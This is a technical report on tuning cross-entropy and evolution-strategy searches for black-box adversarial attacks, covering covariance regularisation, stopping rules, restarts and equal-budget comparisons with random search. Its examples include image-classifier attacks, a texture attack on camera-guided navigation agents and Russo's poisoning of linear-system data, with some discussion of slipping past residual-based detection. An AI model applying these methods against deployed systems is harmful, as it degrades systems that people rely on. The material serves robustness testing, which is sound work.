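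A low-rank model keeps a few correlated directions and treats everything else as independent. It suits a score with one or two long valleys. If Russo's 1,004 entries formed 502 separate pairs, each with its own valley, a model with ten directions could capture the correlation in only ten pairs. An iteration with five elites also supplies at most four directions, so the attacker has to combine several iterations to find ten.

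The smoothed covariance is already a weighted sum of past elite covariances, plus the λ term and the remaining share of the initial covariance. The attacker can sample from it without building the matrix by storing recent elite deviations, multiplying each by a random number scaled by its weight, and adding independent noise for the λ term. At α = 0.5, storing five elites from each of the last twenty iterations omits only about a millionth of the total weight. For an ImageNet image, these deviations take up 120 MB, compared with 181 GB for the full matrix. Sampling this way does not remove the false correlations in the covariance.

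In one image attack, fitting fewer parameters raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2022) describes this attack, CG-ATTACK, which searches using CMA-ES with a diagonal covariance. A neural network, trained beforehand on attacks against other classifiers, turns each Gaussian draw into an image perturbation. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, with at most 10,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 100 per cent of images when it adjusted only the Gaussian. The success rate fell to 97.2 per cent when it also adjusted the network's first layer, and to 85.2 per cent when it adjusted the whole network. The average number of queries rose from 82 to 528.

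However, CG-ATTACK is weak evidence for diagonal covariances in ordinary searches, because its network converts the Gaussian's independent coordinates into correlated pixel changes. Replacing CMA-ES with either of two simpler evolution strategies changed the success rate by less than four percentage points on each of the four classifiers tested, which suggests that the trained network matters more than the search rule.

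### Noise that fades

A constant λ keeps the mean moving but also prevents the Gaussian from converging closely on a good perturbation. The attacker can instead start with a large λ and reduce it, for example linearly from 0.01 to zero over 500 iterations. On a slope, with very large elite sets, the mean then travels about 35 initial standard deviations, enough to reach an L2 limit of √1,004 ≈ 31.7 from the centre. With λ fixed at 0.001, it travels 18.5.

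Szita and Lőrincz (2006), in *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, tuned the weights of a formula that rates possible Tetris moves. They added fading noise to keep the variances of those weights from collapsing early, and reported an average of about 350,000 completed lines per game over 30 games. *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* later examined the effect of the noise and reported at least 910,000 lines per game, with a margin of 5 per cent.

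The increase in score from 350,000 to 910,000 can't be attributed to fading noise, because the later work also changed the features in the formula. The rules of the game affect the score even more, as the later approach completed about 35 million lines per game on a simplified version of Tetris.

Adding noise of the same variance to every entry ignores interactions between entries. In the two-number valley, noise with a variance of 0.001 barely matters, since the variance across the valley is 0.01. Noise with a variance of 0.1 would make the Gaussian more than three times too wide across the valley and hardly change its length. The noise also does more harm in higher dimensions, because a variance of λ adds λk to a candidate's expected squared length.

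### Searching over fewer numbers

The attacker can avoid much of the covariance problem by reducing k. The search then works on a short list of numbers, which a fixed rule turns into a full perturbation before each query.

Qiu and colleagues reduced k by searching over a coarse grid, where each value changes a whole block of pixels. This makes the full covariance matrix about 2,400 times smaller. They didn't run the same search at full resolution, so their results don't show how much the grid helped.

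A tile is a small pattern that repeats across the image. *You Only Query Once* searches for a single perturbation that works on many images. Its CMA-ES attacks on ImageNet classifiers worked best with tiles of 3 × 3 pixels when any wrong answer counted as success. Such a tile has 27 numbers, so its full covariance has only 378 distinct entries. The attacker still needs at least 28 elites for the estimated covariance to have spread in every direction.

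The attacker can also search over low frequencies. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. Along an axis of d pixels, wave number j has the value

cos(π(i + ½)j/d)

at pixel i, so a small j means a slow change across the image. The attacker searches over the weights of the slow waves and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis reduces a 224 × 224 image from 150,528 numbers to 2,352. With the usual scaling, the transform preserves the L2 norm, so the attacker can apply an L2 limit directly to the weights. An L∞ limit still has to be checked on the pixels.

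The CG-ATTACK experiments provide a direct comparison because they vary only the share of frequencies. The table gives results against a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on each of two datasets.

| Share of frequencies kept per axis | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: mean queries | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 973 | 100% | 82 |
| Half | 80.5% | 597 | 84.2% | 288 |
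| A quarter | 95.4% | 373 | 61.3% | 897 |
| An eighth | 97.3% | 210 | not reported | not reported |

The same restriction helped on large images but hurt on small ones. Keeping a quarter of the frequencies per axis leaves a CIFAR-10 image with only 192 numbers. The paper attributes the decline to the network being harder to train when the images lose so much information. The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline comes from this effect and how much from the loss of harmful perturbations, or how large the gain would be for a search without a trained network.

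Reducing k helps only if the smaller space contains more than its share of the harmful directions. For a linear score, 500 candidates and an elite fraction of 0.27, the earlier formula gives an alignment of 0.04 with k = 150,528 and 0.28 with k = 2,352. But a random subspace of 2,352 dimensions would contain only an eighth of the slope's length, so the alignment with the true slope would be 0.28/8, or about 0.04 again. This original calculation implies that the benefit has to come from knowing something about the target.

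That knowledge may not carry over to other targets. The score in Russo's experiment measures how badly the altered recording fits a linear model. The machine's state hardly changes between measurements 0.05 seconds apart, so adding a constant to a state variable leaves each value close to the one before, but a change that alternates in sign disturbs every step. An attacker who kept only low frequencies, as in the image attack, would therefore exclude many of the strongest perturbations.

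How small the tiles can be also depends on the goal of the attack. In *You Only Query Once*, attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer generally failed with small tiles. Against ImageNet classifiers, CMA-ES needed tiles of 20 × 20 pixels, or 1,200 numbers, and the attacks on smaller images used no tiling. The low-frequency search would have excluded nearly all the 3 × 3 tiles that worked in the easier attacks, because a pattern that repeats every three pixels contains only rapid changes, apart from a uniform shift in colour.

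At the extreme, a few parameters describe a whole texture. In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked programs that use camera images to follow written directions through simulated buildings. They overlaid the images with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that resembles haze or dust on a lens. When they fixed the texture's structure and adjusted only how they applied it, the attack succeeded in 26.97 to 33.71 per cent of cases, depending on the texture. These percentages match 24 and 30 successes out of 89, so the difference may be due to chance.

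The choice of search method still mattered when there were few parameters. With Perlin textures, a Bayesian search succeeded in 19.10 per cent of cases and an evolution strategy in 39.33 per cent. Li and colleagues' own search reached 47.87 per cent, but it could add a new texture in each round, so its final perturbations could be more complex than any single texture.

A failed search over tiles or low frequencies is evidence only about perturbations of that kind. A tester can reduce the risk of missing other kinds by widening the search in stages, for instance from a grid of 28 × 28 blocks to one of 56 × 56. The finer grid can also represent the best perturbation from the coarse grid, so the tester can use it as the starting mean.

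### Choosing λ from the run log

Logging the average variance and the scores usually shows whether λ is badly chosen. The attacker can compute the average variance from the diagonal of Σ without any queries. Scoring the mean itself takes one extra query per iteration.

| Logged quantity | λ too small | λ too large |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | keeps falling towards zero | levels off while candidates still differ widely |
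| Scores within one iteration | almost identical | still widely spread late in the run |
| Score at the mean | about the same as the candidates' scores | often above the best candidate's score |
| Entries beyond the size limit | number hardly changes between candidates | many new violations in every iteration |
| Program errors | the factorisation may fail | none from this cause |

With few elites, if the average variance settles near N_eλ, which is 0.005 at Russo's settings, the regulariser is determining the spread and the scores have little influence on it. With five elites, the average variance normally fluctuates by about a third around this level. The largest eigenvalue may then stay above the stopping threshold, in which case the run continues to its iteration limit.

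The signs of a λ that is too small also appear when the search has reached a real peak. The attacker can tell the two apart by raising λ tenfold for a few iterations. If the elite threshold rises above its earlier level, the Gaussian had become too narrow. The wider candidates score worse at a peak, so the threshold falls. Ten such iterations use 500 queries at Russo's settings, and a slow rise may take longer to show with only five elites.

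## When to stop and which perturbation to return

An attacker who needs only one failure can stop at the first perturbation that makes the target fail. A tester who wants the worst failure has to judge from the run whether more queries would help, because the maximum score is unknown.

### Five stopping tests

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of Σ at most ε | the Gaussian is narrow in every direction | whether it narrowed around a good perturbation | worst failure |
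| Largest standard deviation of any entry below ε | every single entry has nearly settled | spread along a direction that combines many entries | worst failure |
| Elite threshold unchanged for several iterations | the best candidates have stopped improving | progress too slow to notice | worst failure |
| First successful perturbation | a failure | stronger or smaller perturbations | any failure |
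| Query budget spent | the cost limit | whether the search was still improving | either, as a backstop |

The first two tests differ in units and in what they measure. An eigenvalue is a variance, so Russo's ε of 1.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.22. If 1,004 entries each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are perfectly correlated, the largest eigenvalue is 10.04, and candidates vary along one line with a standard deviation of 3.2. A test of single entries with ε = 0.2 would still stop the run. The two tests are equivalent when the covariance is diagonal.

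Neither test shows whether a perturbation is good. Kroese and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁵ with fixed smoothing on both of their ten-variable functions. One run stopped at the optimum after 23 iterations, but the other stopped after 29 at a suboptimal value of 7.5.

Their printed program also uses a different stopping test from the one they describe. They say the run ends when every standard deviation is below ε, but the MATLAB loop continues only while every standard deviation is above ε, so it ends as soon as one of them falls to ε. The variables of the Rosenbrock function converge in order, so the first could end the run while the tenth is still changing. This may explain why the final mean in the dynamic run was 1.0013 in the first entry but only 0.9466 in the tenth.

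A run can also end when the elite threshold reaches a preset level, as in the rare-event version that De Boer and colleagues describe. With the margin score and a level of zero, the search stops once at least N_e of the N candidates succeed. This rule suits a tester who wants many examples of failure.

The budget is the only test that doesn't depend on the state of the search. Hu and Chang, in *A Population-Based Cross-Entropy Method with Dynamic Sample Allocation*, analyse when to stop drawing from fixed distributions. They add 1 each time a draw enters the list of the L best scores and subtract C for every draw. It is best to stop when the chance of entering the list is no greater than C, and if C = 0 it is never best to stop early. If a new entry is worth 50 queries, C is 0.02, and it takes about 150 draws in a row without a new entry to be 95 per cent confident that the chance has fallen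 below C. The result applies only within a single iteration, since refitting the Gaussian may raise the chance again.

### Russo's threshold of 1.5

Russo starts with the identity matrix as the covariance and stops when the largest eigenvalue is at most 1.5. The identity's eigenvalues are all 1, so the starting covariance would already pass. The run continues only because Russo applies the test after each update, and the first update greatly increases the largest eigenvalue. The figures below are original calculations for this report.

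The first fit has only four nonzero eigenvalues. They average 201, and chance spreads them between roughly 180 and 220. After smoothing, the largest is about

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (220 + 0.001) = 110.5,

so the test fails by a wide margin.

Each update keeps half of the old covariance, so the largest eigenvalue can at most halve and can't fall from 110 to 1.5 before the eighth iteration. In practice it takes longer, because the total variance falls by only 10 per cent per iteration on average if the scores don't affect the spread. The total then settles near 5, mostly in a few directions, and the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around 2. It would probably dip below 1.5 by chance between the 50th and the 100th iteration, after 2,500 to 5,000 of the 25,000 queries allowed.

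The same threshold would fail with more candidates. With ten elites per dimension, the largest eigenvalue of the first fit would be only 1.73, smoothing would reduce it to 1.37, and the run would end after one iteration. The threshold works at Russo's settings because five elites give such a poor estimate of the covariance. An ε well below the starting variance avoids this problem if the search can reach it.

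### Thresholds the search can't reach

The regulariser λ keeps every eigenvalue at or above λ, so an ε below λ never ends a run. The lowest variance the search can reach is often much higher than λ. On a round bowl in 1,004 dimensions, with ρ = 0.1 and unlimited candidates, selection removes only about 7.8 per cent of the variance per iteration, so the variance levels off at λ/0.078, or about 13λ.

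With few elites, the lower limit on the largest eigenvalue is higher still. Even if all 1,004 variances had fallen to λ = 0.001, a candidate would lie at a squared distance of about 1 from the mean. A covariance matrix fitted to five such candidates has eigenvalues of about 0.2 in four directions, and smoothing reduces these to about 0.1. In general, the largest eigenvalue can't fall much below αkλ/N_e, which is 100 times λ at Russo's settings. An attacker who chose ε = 0.05, thinking that 50 times λ was cautious, would always run to the iteration limit. These limits are also original calculations.

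Entries that have no effect on the score cause a similar problem, even without λ. Selection doesn't narrow them, so their variance falls only because dividing by N_e slightly underestimates it and because of other sampling error. With 100 elites and α = 0.5, the variance of such an entry takes hundreds of iterations to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value. One irrelevant pixel can therefore keep a spread test from passing long after the rest of the perturbation has settled.

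The number of extra iterations a stricter ε requires depends on the smoothing rule. On a slope with ρ = 0.1 and ε measured as a standard deviation, making ε ten times smaller adds about four iterations under fixed smoothing with α = 0.8. Under the dynamic smoothing of Kroese and colleagues, it roughly triples the number of iterations. Their tolerances range from 0.05 to 10⁻⁸, but few attacks need the smallest of these. If a classifier accepts images with 256 levels per colour, neighbouring levels are 0.004 apart, and sampling with a standard deviation much smaller than that produces mostly identical images.

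### Slow progress and stagnation

De Boer and colleagues stop their discrete search when the elite threshold has not changed for several iterations, for example five. This works in the coin-flip example, where the threshold reached the maximum of 10 and stayed there. With a continuous score, the threshold almost never repeats exactly, so the attacker has to allow a tolerance.

If the attacker sees only labels, the stopping test can end the search too early. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 succeeds and the elite set holds five of 50. The elite threshold stays at zero unless five candidates succeed in the same iteration, so the run almost certainly ends after six iterations. About a quarter of such runs would stop even though at least one of their 300 candidates had succeeded.

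Heavy smoothing makes steady progress hard to see. With 50 candidates and five elites, chance alone makes the elite threshold vary by about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. On a slope, the threshold rises by more than half a standard deviation per iteration with α = 0.5, so progress is obvious. With α = 0.05, it rises by only about 0.06 standard deviations and would appear to fall in slightly more than 40 per cent of iterations. Comparing the average of the last 20 thresholds with the average of the 20 before removes most of this noise.

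Kroese and colleagues' successful Rosenbrock run shows that a stopping rule can end a search long before it reaches its best result. They were minimising, and the threshold fell from 21.1 at iteration 100 to 7.2 at iteration 200 and 3.4 at iteration 300. A rule that stops when the threshold improves by less than 5 per cent over five iterations would have ended the run at around iteration 200, with a result close to the 7.5 at which fixed smoothing stalled. The search went on to reach 0.012.

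De Boer and colleagues describe a version of the method that adjusts N and stops in either of two cases. If the best score is identical for several iterations, they call the result reliable. If the search draws the maximum number of candidates several times in a row, say three, without improving either the best score or the elite threshold, they call the problem hard and the result unreliable. The first label can be wrong, because a search stuck on a local optimum can also return the same best score repeatedly. The second takes many queries to reach. With 1,004 variables and a maximum of 20 candidates per variable, three such iterations take 60,240 queries.

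### The best candidate or the final mean

Russo returns the best candidate from the whole run. The attacker could also return the final mean, which takes one more query to score. In the Rosenbrock run, the final mean scored almost the same as the best candidate of the last iteration (0.014 and 0.012).

Near a smooth peak in many dimensions, the mean is usually better than the best sampled candidate. Suppose the score falls with the squared distance from the optimum, and the Gaussian has the same standard deviation σ in each of 1,004 entries. Each candidate is then about 31.7σ from the mean, with nearly all of that distance in directions that don't improve the score. By an original calculation, the mean beats the best of 50 candidates unless the optimum is more than about 222σ from the mean, which is seven times as far as a typical candidate.

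The mean does badly when good perturbations lie on opposite sides of the starting point. If x and −x are both strong attacks, for example, their mean is zero, which is no attack. Russo's score is convex, so the mean of several candidates can't score higher than the average of their scores. Because an untested mean doesn't prove that the system can fail, the safest course is to rescale the mean to the size limit, score it and keep it only if it beats the best candidate.

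When scores are noisy, the best recorded score is biased upward, and the bias grows with the length of the run. Among 25,000 scores made of pure noise, the highest is about four standard deviations above the average. If the noise and the true differences between candidates have equal variance, half of the winner's apparent lead is noise. The score of the sampling distribution's mean doesn't have this bias if the attacker measures it with new queries.

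The attacker can reduce the bias by querying the 20 best candidates 50 times each. This takes 1,000 queries, or 4 per cent of a search of 25,000. The candidate with the best average in this second round still has a slightly inflated score, so its published score should come from a further batch of queries. The unaltered input also needs repeated queries. If a simulated vehicle crashes in 2 per cent of runs without any attack, 25,000 harmless perturbations would produce about 500 crashes, and a search that stops at any failure would end at the first of them.

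### What the convergence theorems prove

The clearest convergence results are for discrete problems. Margolin (2005), in *On the Convergence of the Cross-Entropy Method*, proved that some modified versions of the method converge as the number of iterations goes to infinity. *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (2007) shows that a popular implementation converges and finds an optimal solution with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It also gives conditions under which the search eventually generates an optimal solution with probability 1.

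A simple bound, not taken from either paper, shows why such a guarantee may require very heavy smoothing. Suppose that the search has to find a string of n zeros and ones, and that every elite candidate so far has been wrong in every position. After t iterations, each position still has the right value with probability

½(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₜ),

and a candidate is entirely right with the nth power of this probability. If α is constant, these powers shrink so fast that their sum over all iterations is finite, and the search may never draw the right string. If αₜ = 1/(nt), they shrink only in proportion to 1/t. Their sum is then infinite, and the search draws the right string eventually with probability 1. For n = 1,004 this means a smoothing factor of about 0.001 in the first iteration and 0.0001 in the tenth. De Boer and colleagues got their best results with factors between 0.4 and 0.9,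 so this bound gives no assurance at practical settings.

The discrete results don't carry over directly to a Gaussian, which has zero probability of drawing any particular point, so a proof has to show that the search comes close to the optimum before the variance vanishes. Hu and Chang prove a weaker property that covers Gaussians. For a fixed threshold γ, the exact smoothed update never lowers the probability of drawing a candidate that scores at least γ. The update is exact if the attacker fits the new distribution to the true distribution of successful candidates, which would take unlimited samples.

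Their update blends the old distribution with the elite candidates before fitting, whereas Russo smooths the mean and covariance separately. The inequality also holds for separate smoothing if λ = 0, because that update also makes the elite candidates more probable on average than they were under the old Gaussian.

The search can improve in this sense and still converge prematurely. On a slope with ρ = 0.1 and no smoothing, the first exact update raises the chance of reaching the old threshold from 10 to 88 per cent. Each later update does the same for its own threshold, but the mean never moves more than 2.98 initial standard deviations from its starting point. Errors in the fit, which are very large with five elites in 1,004 dimensions, also affect the next iteration because the attacker draws the next elite set from the fitted Gaussian.

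Hu and Hu (2009), in *On the performance of the cross-entropy method*, study convergence and its speed by linking the method to stochastic approximation. This is a family of procedures that repeatedly take a small step in a direction measured with noise. The smoothed mean has the same form:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + αₜ(μ̂ₜ − μₜ).

The usual textbook conditions for such procedures require the step sizes αₜ to have an infinite sum, so that the search can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Steps of 1/t satisfy both, but Russo's constant step size of 0.5 fails the second. In the dynamic smoothing of Kroese and colleagues, the factor for the spread falls roughly as 3.5/t and so satisfies both, but the factor for the mean stays at 0.8 and so fails the second. Even when both conditions hold, the procedure may settle on a local optimum.

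Kroese and colleagues wrote that the method's convergence was "not yet fully understood" and relied on numerical tests to support it. An attacker with a few thousand queries must also rely on empirical results. The theorems don't justify treating a finished run as proof that no stronger perturbation exists.

### Restarting after a stall

When the spread or the elite threshold indicates a stall and queries remain, the attacker can restart and keep the best perturbation from all runs. If a run of 5,000 queries succeeds one time in five, five independent runs have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success, while a single run of 25,000 queries may use most of them on nearly identical candidates.

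Restarts help only if the new run can end somewhere else. On the two-peak score, repeated runs from −6 with a standard deviation of 2 would nearly always finish at the lower peak. Kroese and colleagues suggest drawing the starting mean at random from the whole search interval, which would start about half the runs on the side of the higher peak. In 1,004 dimensions, a new random seed is enough to send the search elsewhere, because the average of five elites lies a distance of about 14 from the start in an almost random direction.

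Restarting doesn't correct a bad setting. On the Rosenbrock function, the run with dynamic smoothing used a million queries. That would have been enough for 34 attempts with fixed smoothing, quite possibly without finding a solution. After two or three similar stalls, it makes more sense to change the smoothing, the number of candidates or λ than to restart again.

Hu and Chang run several searches in parallel. They start with K distributions spread over the search space and draw a few candidates from each. Each further query goes to the distribution with the highest estimated chance of producing a candidate that reaches the current elite threshold. After N queries, they update all K distributions and begin the next round. A promising search therefore receives most of the queries, and the attacker doesn't have to decide when the others have stalled. With K = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy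 method.

They estimate each chance from the candidates of all K distributions, weighting each candidate by the ratio of the densities. These weights become unreliable in high dimensions. If two Gaussians in 1,004 dimensions have the same spread and their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every entry, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3.2. A weight whose logarithm is one standard deviation above average is then 24 times the typical weight, so a handful of candidates would determine where the queries go.

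## Cross-entropy search against random Gaussian search

In random Gaussian search, the attacker draws every candidate from one fixed Gaussian and keeps the best. The first iteration of the cross-entropy method does the same, so any advantage must come from the queries after the first N. In theory, the advantage can be very large in a thousand dimensions. Russo's experiment compares the two searches on unequal terms. The figures in this section were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

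### The best of n random draws

Take a linear score S(x) = a·x and rescale every candidate to the same length r. The score is then proportional to the candidate's alignment with the slope. A standard Gaussian draw has a component along the slope that is itself a standard normal number, and its length is close to √k. The best of n draws therefore has an average alignment of about

E[max of n standard normal numbers]/√k.

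The numerator grows very slowly, from 2.25 for 50 draws to 2.51 for 100 and 4.07 for 25,000. With k = 1,004, the alignment is 0.07 after 50 queries, 0.08 after 100 and 0.13 after 25,000. Increasing the budget 250-fold, from 100 queries to 25,000, raises the attacker's score from 8 to 13 per cent of the best possible.

The five elites chosen from 50 candidates have an alignment of about 0.05 on average, but their mean has an alignment of about 0.12, by the formula in the discussion of elite selection. Random search needs about 7,500 draws to match that mean.

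The gap between the two methods widens as the target alignment rises. To reach an alignment of 0.5 in 1,004 dimensions, random search would need about 10⁶⁴ draws, while a single elite average needs about 830 candidates at the best elite fraction.

Cross-entropy search gains little over random search when there are only a few dimensions. The table gives the median alignment for random search and the approximate alignment of an elite mean. The third row corresponds to a tile of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours.

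| k | Best of 100 draws | Best of 25,000 draws | Mean of the best 5 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 1,004 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

### Why the gain reaches the candidates late

The elite mean isn't a candidate. In Russo's version the attacker scores only draws from the Gaussian, and every draw adds fresh scatter to the mean. If the mean has length m and alignment A, and each entry of a candidate varies around it with standard deviation σ, a typical candidate has an alignment of about

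A/√(1 + kσ²/m²).

The alignment is 71 per cent of A when the scatter σ√k equals the length of the mean, and it approaches A only when the scatter is much smaller than that.

After one iteration at Russo's settings, the smoothed mean has a length of about 7, and the candidates lie about 30 from it. A typical candidate in the second iteration has an alignment of 0.03, and the best of 50 reaches about 0.08, hardly more than the 0.07 from the first iteration. The attacker could get 0.12 with one extra query by rescaling the mean to the size limit and scoring it. A comparison that stops after a few iterations and measures only the candidates would therefore miss most of the search's progress.

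The scatter has to become short relative to the mean. Either the Gaussian can shrink, or the mean can move so far from the origin that the scatter hardly matters after rescaling. The mean cannot move that far if the attacker fits the Gaussian to corrected candidates, because the mean of those candidates is never longer than the size limit.

An attacker who keeps the covariance fixed and moves only the mean gets an alignment after t iterations of

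i/√(i² + (k − 1)/(tN_e)),

where i is the average height of the elites up the slope, here 1.70 standard deviations. This is the formula for one iteration with t times as many elites. It gives 0.47 after 20 iterations, or 1,000 queries, and 0.94 after 500 iterations. Random search with the same 25,000 queries reaches 0.13. The full method would do less well than this on a linear score, because its steps shorten as the Gaussian narrows and a covariance fitted to five elites sends most of the scatter into a few arbitrary directions.

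### Random noise and worst-case noise

The same geometry explains why classifiers that withstand random noise can still fail under a tiny, deliberately chosen change. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance D from an image. A perturbation with alignment c crosses the boundary once its length reaches D/c. A random direction has an alignment of around 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful perturbation.

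Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for linear classifiers with any number of classes, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the input dimension. The result holds up to constants and with high probability. The ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Keeping the best of many random draws reduces it only slowly. At d = 1,004, the ratio falls from 31.7 to 12.6 with 100 draws and to 7.8 with 25,000.

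Fawzi and colleagues also analyse a mixed case, in which the attacker finds the shortest successful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. This perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full d-dimensional space. If the subspace has one per cent of the dimensions, the perturbation is about ten times as long, which may still be too small to notice in an image.

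This mixed case also limits what an attacker can learn from one batch. Every weighted combination of 50 random draws lies in a random 50-dimensional subspace, so its alignment can't be much above √(50/1,004) = 0.22. The elite mean has an alignment of 0.12, a little over half of that. An attacker who weights all 50 draws by their scores, with negative weights for low scorers, gets close to 0.22 on a linear score. The cross-entropy method uses only the ranks of five candidates, which loses some of this information but makes it less sensitive to the scale of the scores.

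For curved boundaries and a single random direction, the result of Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, which is about 750,000 times for the ImageNet image. Few would expect to verify this for a neural network, so the theorem alone would be weak support for applying the √d rule to real classifiers. However, Fawzi and colleagues also tested the estimates on deep networks and found them very accurate. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to noise drawn uniformly from balls in other norms and to Gaussian noise with correlated entries, and again found that their bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

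When a random search in high dimension finds no failure, the tester has evidence that the classifier withstands random noise, but very little evidence about other perturbations. One a hundredth as long as those tried may still cause a failure.

### Russo's three solvers

Russo compared the cross-entropy method with random Gaussian search and a solver that uses derivatives, all attacking the 200-step recording described earlier. At each step the machine follows

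xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where xₜ is the state, uₜ the control signal and wₜ random noise. The victim estimates the matrices A and B by least squares. With four state variables and one control signal, these matrices hold 20 numbers, and the attacker wants them to be badly wrong.

The attacker changes the recorded states by Δxₜ and the control signals by Δuₜ. In the victim's equations, these changes act like an additional disturbance

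dₜ = Δxₜ₊₁ − AΔxₜ − BΔuₜ.

The attacker doesn't know the true A and B, so Russo substitutes the estimates from the unaltered recording. If Rₜ is the residual that those estimates leave at step t, the score is

S = ∑ ‖dₜ‖² + 2 ∑ Rₜ·dₜ.

This is the increase in the total squared residual from adding dₜ to each Rₜ, with the fitted model held fixed. The appendix uses a longer expression that accounts for the victim refitting the model. Russo calls that expression convex too, but it contains a matrix that depends on the altered recording, so only the short formula is certain to be convex.

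The two changes are limited to a fraction δ of the norms of the recorded signals. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Systems*, the published version of Russo's paper, plots the results for δ between 0.0001 and 0.1.

The three solvers worked as follows:

| Solver | How it finds a perturbation | Evaluations of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave programming | replaces the score with its tangent plane at the current perturbation, maximises that within the limits, and repeats | not stated; uses derivatives |
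| Cross-entropy method | M = 500, N = 50, ρ = 0.1, α = 0.5, λ = 0.001, ε = 1.5 | up to 25,000 |
| Random Gaussian search | draws from one Gaussian, rescaled to respect the limits, and keeps the largest error | 100 |

Convex-concave programming suits this score because a convex function never lies below its tangent planes. Exactly maximising the tangent plane at the current point therefore can't lower the true score, though the solver can still stop at a local optimum.

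Russo reports averages over 100 runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The results appear only as curves, and Russo doesn't rank the three solvers in the text or state how far apart their results were. The curves show the error in the fitted matrices, the result of a test on the residuals, and the angle between the original estimate and the error that the attack causes.

The text's only firm conclusion is that the residual test easily detects the attacks. A short calculation shows how little the attacker can increase the residual without being detected. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total squared residual without an attack has an expected value of 7.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would then detect an increase of little more than 8 per cent. The attacker in this experiment tries to increase this total, so a better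 search makes the attack easier to detect.

Two details of the set-up are unclear. Russo gives 0.1 as the standard deviation of the noise in the main text but as its variance in the appendix. The formula relating the machine's output to its control signal is written in s, the variable for continuous time, which makes the machine unstable, with its fastest-growing motion increasing about 3,000-fold over the ten seconds of recording. The same coefficients describe a stable machine if the formula is read in z, the variable for discrete time. Because the size limit is a fraction of the recorded states, the same δ could allow very different absolute changes in the two cases.

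### What the unequal budgets can explain

The cross-entropy search could use 250 times as many evaluations as random search, so a higher curve for cross-entropy wouldn't by itself show that updating the Gaussian helps. The best-of-n calculation gives a rough limit on how much the extra evaluations alone could help. On a linear score, raising the number of random draws from 100 to 25,000 improves the result by a factor of 4.07/2.51, or 1.6. The extra evaluations could explain an advantage of that size, but probably not a fivefold or tenfold one. The actual difference in evaluations may also have been smaller, because the stopping threshold of 1.5 could have ended many runs early.

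The score is close to linear only for small disturbances. The residuals have a total length of about 2.8, so a disturbance of length L (all the dₜ taken together) that points in the same direction adds 5.6L to the score through the linear term and L² through the squared term. For the best of 100 random disturbances spread evenly over all 800 numbers, the linear term is only about 0.5L. The squared term therefore dominates for random draws once L exceeds about 0.5, while a well-aimed attack gains mostly from the linear term until L reaches 5.6. When the squared term dominates, every direction raises the score, so drawing at random is less of a handicap. The gap between the solvers should therefore be proportionally largest at small δ.

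None of the plots show the score directly. The residual test comes closest, since its result depends directly on the total squared residual. The attacker ultimately wants to cause error in the fitted matrices, but one search can raise the residuals more than the other and still cause a smaller error. Differences in the error curve therefore depend on both how well each search works and how good a proxy the score is for the error.

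The paper gives no rule for keeping the cross-entropy candidates within the size limit, which adds another uncertainty. In the paper's public code, *data-poisoning-linear-systems*, Russo names the script for the experiment and supplies the original data in compressed form, but the accompanying instructions don't give a rule either. If one search rescaled every candidate to the full limit and the other penalised or shortened its candidates, the curves would partly reflect that difference.

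The problem is also an unusual choice for a black-box search, because the attacker knows the formula for the score and can compute its gradient. At small δ, a single gradient points almost exactly in the best direction, which random search would practically never find in 1,004 dimensions. The attacker doesn't have to query the victim either, since a home computer can evaluate the formula thousands of times a minute. Russo's second attack, designed to pass the statistical tests, involves a non-convex problem with 2,504 variables. Russo solved it with sequential quadratic programming, which uses derivatives, rather than with either sampling method. At a limit of 0.05, the attack produced an average error of about 2 in A and 0.15 in B without visible signs in the test statistics.

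The experiment is therefore good evidence that bounding the size of a perturbation doesn't hide it. As a comparison of the cross-entropy method with random search, it shows at most that both can run on the same poisoning problem. The 100 repetitions are a strength because they reduce chance variation, but they can't correct for unequal budgets.

### An equal-budget protocol

A fair comparison gives both searches the same target, score, starting Gaussian, size limit and correction rule. The tester can then use one set of N draws for both the first iteration of the cross-entropy method and the first N candidates of random search. Sharing these draws removes some of the chance variation, and the results can differ only from query N + 1 onward.

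The tester should count every query, including those used to score the mean, repeat noisy measurements and tune the settings. Tuning needs particular care because the cross-entropy method has an elite fraction, a smoothing factor and a regulariser to adjust, while random search has little besides its spread. It is safest to choose all settings on one group of targets and compare the searches on another.

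Zarzecki and Arabas offer a partial model for testing cross-entropy search against random Gaussian search, though they didn't include random search. They gave seven optimisers equal budgets, used default settings from a software library and ran each method 100 times per image. They recorded the success rate, the queries needed for the first success and the strength of the perturbation.

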